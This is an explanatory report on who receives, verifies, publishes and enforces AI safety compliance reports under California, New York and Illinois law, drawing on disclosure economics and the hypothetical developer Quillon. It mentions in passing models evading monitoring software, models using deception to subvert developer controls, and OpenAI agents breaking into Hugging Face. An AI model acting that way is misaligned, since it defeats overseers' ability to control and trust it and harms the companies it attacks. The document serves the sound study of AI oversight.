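# Who receives, verifies and publishes AI safety compliance reports

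## What AI safety compliance reports are and who handles them

In an AI safety compliance report, a developer tells a public authority or the public how it has met a safety law, a pledge or its own published safety rules. At first, developers wrote these reports voluntarily. Several leading companies published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and many signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, but how well the frameworks work in practice is uncertain.

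Legislators have since made part of this compulsory. California acted in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers therefore produce many documents about their own safety, but how far a regulator, a court or a customer can rely on them depends mostly on what other people do with them afterwards.

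### The kinds of report

The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Four of the documents below come from *California SB 53* (2025). The audit report comes from the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law firms Cooley and Skadden have both summarised the Illinois act, Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

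| Document | Writer | Content | Reader | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developer | How the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, limits the risks, secures its models and handles incidents | The public | Yearly review; material changes go online within 30 days, with reasons |
| Transparency report or system card | Any frontier developer; large ones add the risk summaries | Release date, intended uses and restrictions; summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | The public | Before or at release |
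| Summary of risk assessments | Large developer | Catastrophic risk from models in use inside the company | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | Any frontier developer | What happened, when, and why it qualifies as critical | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; faster, and to any appropriate authority, where life is at imminent risk |
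| Audit report | Outside auditor | Whether the developer substantially complied, each deviation, recommendations | State agency and attorney general; the public gets a redacted copy | Yearly; the developer files and publishes within 30 days of receiving it |

The safety framework sets out in advance what the company will do, which gives others a standard for judging its conduct. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, stress that these promises are binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, the company largely decides what to promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage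 catastrophic risk. A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily, and a truthful report may describe poor practice.

A system card is a longer document that describes a model's properties and risks. Companies were already publishing system cards with new models, and California accepts one in place of a separate transparency report. The quarterly summary covers models used inside the company, which the public may never see. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that late amendments removed the underlying assessments from public view. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries either.

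Incident reports cover a narrow range of events. California counts four things as a critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Under these definitions, an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody seems to count only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or uses deception to subvert its developer's controls.

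### Five jobs in the life of a report

Someone has to write a compliance report, and others have to receive it, verify it, publish it and enforce the law if it turns out to be false or to reveal a breach. Quillon, an invented developer, has $2 billion in revenue and one model above the threshold. In its framework, Quillon promises that a test team will check whether a new model can evade the monitoring software before staff use the model widely inside the company. In March the team runs the test and finds nothing. Engineers then train the model for six more weeks, and staff begin using the new version without anyone repeating the test. In its next quarterly summary, Quillon states that it has assessed the model and found the risk low, and every word of that statement is arguably true.

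Quillon's safety staff have to write the report, since nobody else knows which tests the company ran. If no law or pledge required a report, an authority would have to learn of the test by asking the right employee the right question. But the person who drafts the summary may never have heard about the extra training.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summary. A receiving authority knows which report was due, from whom, and whether it came. If Quillon only had to post its summaries on a website, no official would be responsible for noticing a missing one. California requires the office to review incident reports, but for the quarterly summaries it requires the office only to provide a confidential channel and restrict access to staff who need to know.

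Nobody in California has to verify the summary. The expert group whose 2025 report shaped the bill advocated a "trust but verify" approach, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, and an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The California Assembly analysis of that version put the start at 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns. Illinois does require audits. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit duty a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it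 has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. An auditor at Quillon who compared the test log with the model's version history would probably find the mismatch within a day. Without an auditor, the mistake goes uncorrected, and Quillon's own directors may never hear of it.

Quillon also does most of the publishing. It puts its framework and system card online and may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The quarterly summary stays in the state's files, so an insurer that covers a hospital running Quillon's model, or a regulator in another state, learns nothing from it unless someone passes it on. The same is true of any check whose results are not published.

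The attorney general enforces the law and could pursue Quillon for two violations. The first is making a false or misleading statement, but California excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and the drafter of the summary would probably qualify. The second is breaching the framework, which has no such exception. The attorney general might well win on the second but will never try, because nothing in the file indicates a breach. Without any enforcer, even an auditor's finding of breach would be only advisory.

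An enforcer without a verified record of an incident has to compile one. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation, issued a subpoena and, in November, sued OpenAI. In his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he dismisses much of what OpenAI handed over as public information and "self-serving blog posts". No court has tested that allegation. OpenAI says it has already published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The two sides disagree, in effect, about whether a company's own publications and an outside report it commissioned are enough to establish what happened.

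### Who checks, and what they check

Specialists in conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or process meets stated requirements, classify checks by who performs them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the first party as generally the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent body. Quillon's test team is a first party. A bank that tries to break Quillon's model before licensing it is a second party. The bank has a real interest in the truth but usually can't see the company's internal records. The auditor in Illinois is a third party. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risks from non-compliance as one reason for third-party testing.

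The term "third party" implies less independence than people often assume. In a presentation on secure software, NIST says that a third party has no interest in the deal between seller and buyer but does have a financial interest in the assessment. Outside assessors also vary in how independent they are. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to its systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish what it finds. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, grades independence by whether the developer controls which systems are examined, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are released. An outside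 assessor gets the top grade only if nobody constrains the scope of the inquiry or the wording of the findings.

The names for the checks cause at least as much confusion. Bogen complains that people use audit, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. The clearest definitions come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*:

- Verification is the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example a figure for the computing power that went into training.
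- Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that run them. Most people in the field use the word more narrowly, for a test of what a model can or will do, and the narrow sense is the handier one because it keeps such tests apart from checks on a company's compliance.
- An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

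At Quillon, the March test was an evaluation. Verification would mean finding out whether the team ran it on the version that staff use. An audit would check whether Quillon kept the promises in its framework all year and whether it has internal controls that would catch a skipped test. A model can do well in an evaluation even if the company fails its audit, and a company with a weak framework can pass an audit while its model remains dangerous. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from evaluation results beyond the specific settings of the test. Audits also differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to carry an assurance level, a stated degree of confidence that depends on the audit's scope, access and methods.

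Some people who call for audits want companies to show voluntarily that they meet a set of requirements, while others want evidence that a regulator can use. Bogen argues that these two purposes need different tools, because evidence for enforcement has to establish a specific pattern of facts or show that a system crossed a threshold set in advance.

### What it means to recognise a verifier

Recognition is a formal declaration by a public authority, or a body it trusts, that a verifier is fit for the work, such as an auditor Quillon might hire. It takes several forms.

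ANSI's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a body has formally demonstrated its competence to carry out specific tasks. A laboratory accredited to test encryption has not thereby shown that it can judge whether a model can deceive its monitors. Certification, by contrast, applies to the product, process or person under examination. A licence permits a firm to do work that it may not do otherwise, and the authority can take the licence away. In designation, an authority appoints a particular body for the purposes of a particular law or treaty. NIST, for example, acted as a designating authority under a mutual recognition agreement between the United States and the EU, a role that Collins discusses in *Conformity Assessment in the North American Market*. Notified bodies in EU product law hold their position by designation, and the independent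 verification organizations in several US bills would hold theirs by designation or licence.

Mere registration differs from all of these because it only puts a firm's name on a list, and whoever keeps the list doesn't have to assess the firm's competence. Standards bodies also use the word in a stronger sense. NIST's *Conformity assessment* page, for example, refers to "management system assessment and registration", which involves an examination. It is therefore worth checking which sense a writer means when they call a verifier "registered".

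People also use "recognition" to mean two different results. One is legal standing, where a verifier's finding, under a statute, satisfies a duty, opens a market or goes to an enforcer who can act on it. The other is acceptance, where investors, buyers, insurers or foreign governments believe the finding and act accordingly. Standards experts use separate terms for these. The glossary of ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2004, has separate entries for the acceptance and the acknowledgement of results.

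A verifier can gain acceptance long before any law recognizes it. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the TÜV inspection bodies, which customers now trust worldwide, to that association. In AI, METR's review of an Anthropic risk report likewise carries weight because of METR's reputation and access. Brundage and colleagues count it among the first real audits in the field, at the lowest of their assurance levels. A verifier can also keep its legal standing after losing acceptance. Arthur Andersen was still Enron's legal auditor while it overlooked signs of fraud at the company, which paid it millions for consulting. A verifier of AI developers needs legal standing for an attorney general to act on its findings, and acceptance for anyone else to change what they buy,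 insure or permit.

### Why an unchecked report might carry little weight

A self-report is a compliance report that nobody outside the company has checked. The central claim about self-reports is that they carry little weight until a recognised body has checked them. Brundage and colleagues give the main reasons. Developers compete on capability and speed while also deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, so safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders cannot make up for this by reading the reports more carefully, because many of the decisive details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

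There are several objections to the claim. California punishes false statements and protects employees who report them, so a self-report is already more than advertising. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts about themselves, as OpenAI did when it announced the Hugging Face attack. A poor check could also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have stayed wary. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

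If a competent outsider with good access finds Quillon's missing test, the finding is true whether or not any authority has accredited the outsider. Requiring verifiers to be "recognised" is therefore justified only if the people who must rely on the finding cannot judge the verifier themselves, and the body that grants recognition can. The second condition is harder to meet in a field where, as NPR found, evaluators still work without a uniform set of rules.

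## How much a developer's own report proves

A compliance report is evidence of compliance only if developers that comply are more likely to file it than developers that don't. Quillon, for example, wrote in its quarterly summary that it had assessed its model and found the risk low. If a company that had skipped the assessment would nearly always write the same thing, a reader learns almost nothing from that statement. The argument against relying on self-reports depends on how often developers would make such claims falsely. Economists have studied what determines this since the early 1980s, and their first results favoured self-reporting.

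### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he leaves a box unlabelled, a rational buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling. Once sellers of the best goods identify themselves, the next best do the same so that buyers don't mistake their goods for worse ones, and so on down to the worst.

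The general version works the same way. A seller names a set of possible qualities that includes the true one. Suppose he names the third, sixth and seventh on a scale where higher is better. The buyer reasons that a seller with the seventh would have named it alone, and then that a seller with the sixth would have done the same, which leaves the third. So the buyer assumes the worst quality consistent with what the seller disclosed. Quillon's statement that it has "assessed the model" could refer to the version staff now use or to one six weeks older. Under Grossman's rule, the reader should assume the older version, since a company that had tested the current one would have said so.

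Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party tries to influence a decision-maker by choosing which data to provide. In one of his examples, a regulated firm can conceal data from its regulator but can't misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, she adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

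If AI developers were in this position, sceptical readers and a law against lying would be enough. Regulators could assume that anything a developer left out was unfavourable to it, and nobody would need to accredit auditors.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to AI

Sellers in these models are honest because buyers can have their claims checked. Grossman's diamond merchant guarantees a stone's weight in writing, and the buyer can return the stone if "an objective party" finds it lighter. The classic case for voluntary disclosure therefore includes a verifier whose work is cheap and reliable enough to deter lying.

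Grossman excluded claims that nobody can check at reasonable cost. His example is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because the doctor hasn't explained what "best" means. A developer's statement that catastrophic risk is low has much the same defect. Other statements in a compliance report, such as the date of a test or the version of the model tested, are more like the weight of a diamond, but the evidence needed to check them is inside the company. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Such claims are verifiable in principle, but a reader can't treat them as verified until someone with access checks the records.

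Readers must also be able to notice when something is missing. A regulator who doesn't know how many tests Quillon ran can't tell that the summary omits three. Milgrom described another version of his game, in which the interested party reports the information most favourable to its case and withholds the rest. That version is probably closer to the situation of a developer that runs hundreds of tests and chooses which to describe.

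Even a reader who notices the gap may not be able to interpret it, because a careful developer can leave the same gap as a negligent one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* models a seller whose product test occasionally produces no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller had bad results or an inconclusive test, so they overvalue his product when the results were bad. AI developers also have many legitimate reasons for saying little. A test may be unfinished, or a detail may help an attacker or a competitor, and California expressly permits redactions on such grounds.

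Ordinary markets also give reason to doubt that unravelling works as smoothly as in the models. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades. If unravelling worked that smoothly, all but the dirtiest restaurants would already have been advertising their hygiene, and the industry would have had little reason to oppose the rule.

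Economists call a claim cheap talk when nobody can verify it and lying carries no penalty. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, talk can still convey something, but how much depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree. Suppose a model's safety is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to act on the true value, and the developer wants her to act as if it were 0.05 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the action it prefers. Their formula then allows at most three distinguishable messages, roughly "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". Any finer claim near the top would not be credible, because developers with slightly less safe models would make it too. If the developer wants her to act as if the value were 0.25 higher or more, no message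 conveys anything.

A developer shares some interests with the public, since a catastrophe would ruin the company too, so its reports carry some information. But the developer also gains from an early release and from a reputation for safety, and readers can't measure how strongly those motives influence what it writes. In the model, readers can learn only a rough grade from the report, while a regulator deciding whether Quillon broke a particular promise needs a precise fact.

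Grossman had another remedy for qualities that are hard to describe or verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe and more common in badly built cars. A developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes. This might work well for ordinary failures, but catastrophes are rare, so years could pass before a bad developer paid more than a good one, and the bill could exceed what the company is worth. Quillon, with $2 billion in revenue, can't credibly insure the public against a disaster that costs $50 billion.

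### What a clean report adds

A numerical example shows how little a self-report may change a reader's mind. The numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rates for AI developers. Of 100 developers, 80 comply with a safety law and all 80 report that they do. Of the 20 that don't comply, 18 also report compliance, some dishonestly and some because the person who drafted the report didn't know about the violation. That makes 98 reports of compliance, of which 80 are true. Reading one therefore raises the probability that its developer complies from 80% to about 82%.

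Now suppose that a verifier examines all 100 developers, clears every one that complies and catches some of the others.

| What the reader knows about a developer | Compliant developers in this position | Non-compliant developers in this position | Chance that it complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| It filed a clean self-report | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| A verifier that catches 10% of breaches cleared it | 80 | 18 | 82% |
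| A verifier that catches 70% of breaches cleared it | 80 | 6 | 93% |

A clean finding from the poor verifier is exactly as much evidence of compliance as the developer's own clean report. Requiring both a clean self-report and a clean finding helps by less than two percentage points with either verifier, if the verifier is equally likely to catch a breach whether or not the developer confesses to it.

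Verification is more useful where fewer developers comply. If only 50 of the 100 developers comply and the other rates stay the same, a clean self-report raises the reader's belief in compliance from 50% to 53%, while a clean finding from the better verifier raises it to 77%. The example also leaves out false alarms. If the better verifier wrongly failed one in ten compliant developers in the original case, a clean finding would still mean a 92% chance of compliance. But 8 of its 22 adverse findings would be wrong, so an attorney general who acted on every one would pursue 8 compliant developers.

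The assumption that most needs scrutiny is that nine in ten non-compliant developers report compliance. If only half did, a clean self-report would raise belief in compliance to 89%. If only one in ten did, it would raise it to 98%, well above the level reached after a clean finding from the better verifier. Self-reports can therefore be strong evidence where false ones are rare. Fear of exposure might make them rare, but only if someone can expose them, and it does little to prevent mistakes like the one at Quillon, where the drafter believed the report.

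But when a developer admits a breach, a reader can usually believe it without waiting for an auditor. Only two of the 100 developers report a breach, and both have committed one. A developer may still understate how bad its breach was.

### How AI companies' statements have held up

Nobody has measured how often AI companies' safety reports are false. But several groups have scored companies on what they disclose, and the scores give some idea of whether companies report bad news as readily as good news.

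In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the other cases with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

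All 16 companies described what their models can do, which customers want to know, but 11 scored zero on protecting their model weights. The average score for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its main text, but only 17% is possible with 11 zeros and a top score of 67%. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might reasonably keep its defences against theft private, so a zero doesn't show that it neglected security.

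High scores also need careful reading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because several of them make no models that generate either and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their word.

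The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure since 2023. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model once people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may reflect changes in method, since the 2025 edition replaced many indicators and added companies. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

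These results don't fit the theory of unravelling well. If readers assumed the worst about companies that stayed silent, companies with middling practices would disclose more to set themselves apart from the worst ones. Instead, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. In 2024, when the index team first asked companies to submit reports, the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that the team had also scored the year before released some. The companies already had that information or could easily obtain it, but the market hadn't led them to publish it.

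The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, looks at safety practices more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. Some indicators reflect the institute's outlook, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The grades are informed opinions, and a reader with other priorities could rank the companies differently.

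The institute's evidence of broken or altered promises depends less on subjective judgment. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. A company that weakens a promise can truthfully report that it complies with the new version, so readers have to compare both versions to see that the standard has fallen.

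All of these graders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues used only documents that the companies had published. Wan and colleagues asked companies for transparency reports and searched for public information on six that didn't supply one. The Future of Life Institute added news reports, outside tests of released models and survey answers from five of the nine companies. None of the graders could open a company's test logs or compare them with a model's version history. The institute concedes that it can't verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A low grade may therefore reflect poor practice or poor disclosure, and a company can get a good grade by making a false statement that nobody has contradicted.

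The scorecards show that AI companies disclose unevenly and sometimes withdraw disclosures, but not that they often lie. They also show that outsiders couldn't tell how well the companies behave, even after months of study.

### The chemical industry's experience

Testing whether companies that report compliance behave better requires a measure of conduct that is independent of their reports. Such a measure exists for the American chemical industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes of practice for matters such as pollution prevention and safety, and they reported their own progress to the association. The programme did not require outside verification in its early years.

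*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical firms inside and outside the Responsible Care programme. It used 1987 to 1996 emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and tracked each firm's emissions against the amount expected for plants of the same size and type. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

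Firms weren't assigned to the programme at random, and those that joined tended to be the more polluting ones. Members may have faced harder or costlier problems, so the study doesn't prove that joining made any firm do worse. But members didn't improve faster on average, which counts against the idea that a public pledge and self-reported progress produce better conduct on their own.

The register consists of companies' own reports. King and Lenox could still use it because federal law required every covered plant to report quantities of the same chemicals, whether or not its owner had joined the programme, and allowed penalties for failing to report. Some of the figures were surely wrong, but the pounds of a chemical released in a year are much easier to compare and challenge than a company's claim of progress on a code of practice. AI developers' reports might become more useful in the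 same way if they had to state which version of a model the company tested, on what date and with how many attempts, though somebody would still have to check a sample of the entries.

### What self-reports can do

A self-report creates a commitment even if nobody checks it at first. Once Quillon has published its framework, it can't easily deny that it promised to test models before internal use, and in California that promise is enforceable. Precise promises are easier to enforce, because an attorney general can show that a test did not take place by a stated date, but would have to argue over what counts as "appropriate measures". Proving a breach still requires evidence from inside the company, so someone has to check before a court can act.

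Employees can supply that evidence. An engineer who reads that the company tested the current version, and knows that it didn't, can object inside the company or go to the authorities. This only works if the people who know the facts see the statement. California keeps the quarterly summaries confidential, so the engineers who trained Quillon's model for six more weeks might never read the false statement. An authority also can't rely on staff to come forward. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. When an employee does come forward, someone competent has to determine whether she is right.

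Writing a report can also improve a company's own practice, even if no outsider checks it. According to Wan and colleagues, after the 2024 transparency index, companies developed internal processes for collecting the information the researchers had requested. If Quillon had been required to name the tested version in every summary, its drafter would have had to ask the test team for it and might have discovered the mistake. This benefits companies that want to comply, but it doesn't help outsiders tell which companies those are.

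*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the strongest economic case for self-reports. It considers an authority that catches only some violators and offers a lower, certain penalty to those who report themselves. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the authority inspects one company in ten, finding every violation where it looks. A violator expects to pay $100,000 on average. If the authority offers a penalty just below $100,000 to anyone who confesses, violators do better to confess, and breaking the law costs them about as much as before. The authority then only has to inspect one in ten of the companies that haven't confessed. With 100 companies, 20 of them violators, that means eight inspections instead of ten. Confessing also spares violators the risk of a much larger fine.

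The scheme assumes that violators know they have broken the law, but Quillon's drafter did not know this. It also depends on inspections to give violators a reason to confess. If the authority inspects one company in 100, the expected fine falls to $10,000, and the authority has to lower the penalty for confessing to match. If it stops inspecting, a company that keeps quiet expects to pay nothing, so it won't report itself if confessing carries any penalty.

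## Deciding who receives the reports

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme needs an authority that can inspect companies as well as receive their reports of their own violations. Most of the public bodies that now receive AI compliance reports can only take what developers send them, because legislators rarely gave them the power to inspect a developer's files. Legislators did give them a secure inbox and a duty of confidentiality, and in two American states a way to bill developers for the cost.

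### What a receiving authority needs

Developers must have a legal duty to file, and the authority must know which companies have that duty. Revenue is often public, but the computing power used to develop a model usually isn't, so an official who has received nothing from a company can't tell whether it is breaking the law or falls below the reporting threshold.

New York and Illinois require large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that gives its addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois has nearly the same rule but requires yearly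 renewal. California does not require registration, according to a comparison by Latham & Watkins. A register shows only the companies that have filed, but competitors, journalists and employees can read it and notice which ones are missing.

The authority also needs the power to ask questions. An official who reads Quillon's summary should be able to ask which version of the model the team tested, and to insist on seeing the test log. None of the three state acts expressly gives the recipient this power. New York and Illinois require each large developer to name a contact person to receive the authority's inquiries, but this falls short of a duty to answer them. New York may be able to fix this without a new law, because its act lets officials write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or delivery of the safety framework itself. An attorney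 general can demand documents, as California's did after the Hugging Face attack, but would see no reason to in Quillon's case.

Asking good questions about the reports takes technical staff, though the amount of reading is modest. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers today. If ten companies each filed four summaries a year and two specialists each spent three days on every one, the work would take 240 working days, roughly one full-time job. It is harder to find people who can see what a summary leaves out, and to pay them enough to keep them from joining the companies they supervise. New York and Illinois both charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the law, which can help cover these salaries. Neither act defines "pro rata", so officials will have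 to decide whether a company with 50 times Quillon's revenue pays 50 times as much.

Secure storage matters because a frank summary of internal risks reveals a company's weak points, which may include unfinished safeguards and ways a model could evade the monitoring software. Illinois restricts access to officials with a specific need to know, and New York to those authorised to know. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. Developers decide how much detail to include, so they would probably give less detail to an authority with a reputation for leaks.

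Finally, a report that reveals a breach has to reach someone who can sue. Illinois sends incident reports to its emergency agency and its attorney general at the same time, so nobody has to decide whether to pass them on. In New York, the recipient only has to consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, "as appropriate". New York's rule is better for quarterly summaries, because its officials may forward them to other government bodies, while the corresponding Illinois clause mentions only incident reports.

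### Choosing the body

California and Illinois chose emergency agencies. These agencies suit incident reports well because they have staff on duty at all hours, contacts with police and hospitals, and experience with sensitive information. California takes reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which also covers the state's work on cyberattacks. Quarterly summaries usually call for no immediate response, but someone sceptical needs time to compare each one with the last. Emergency agencies don't normally supervise companies in that way.

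In New York, a financial regulator receives the reports. The state put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which examines the confidential records of banks and insurers and already receives their notices of cyberattacks within 72 hours. Its staff are familiar with how companies describe bad news. But much of the department's influence over banks comes from their need for a licence, which AI developers don't need. The department will also have to learn how developers train and test models.

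Filing directly with the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, would be the shortest route to a penalty. However, a company that knows a prosecutor will read its report has good reason to have its lawyers write it, and they will tend to include as little as the law allows. That would defeat the purpose of the quarterly summaries, which are most useful if engineers describe problems before anyone has been hurt. This is less of a problem for incident reports, where the basic facts are harder to leave out.

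The advantage of a product-safety regulator is that it is used to demanding technical files, testing samples and taking products off the market. The EU's AI law grew out of this tradition. But product law usually starts to apply when a company offers something for sale, and Quillon's staff were using the untested version only inside the company.

Government AI institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, employ people who could understand Quillon's test log. But they test models by agreement with developers, and a developer that expected its test results to reach a prosecutor might stop cooperating. An institute could reduce this risk by lending specialists to the authority that receives the reports, instead of receiving them itself.

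For a government starting from nothing, the best arrangement is probably to send the reports to a regulator that has experience supervising companies and specialists on loan from an AI institute, with the enforcer automatically getting a copy of every incident report. An emergency agency could also work if it had its own technical team. Nobody can test this against results yet. Even under California's law, the oldest of the three, the Office of Emergency Services has until January 1, 2027 to send the legislature its first yearly account of incidents, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

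### The three American states

The California Legislature's *CA SB53* has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers submit incident reports and quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services through its portal, but the office is only required to review the incident reports. Members of the public can also use the portal to report a model doing something dangerous. A clause that Kodama and Chen quote lets a developer replace the three-month interval for summaries with another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing.

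New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state more say. A developer needs the office's approval to submit its summaries on a different schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did, so a company can't delay the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. The office must review incident reports but isn't required to check the summaries.

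Commentaries on the New York law do not all describe the same version. The legislature replaced the original text with S.8828, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the amended act. Skadden still gives New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as 100 people. The amended act sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same as in California and Illinois.

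Illinois has two recipients, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the emergency agency). Both receive incident reports within 72 hours and must review them. The quarterly summaries go to the emergency agency, but no one has to check them until the outside audits start.

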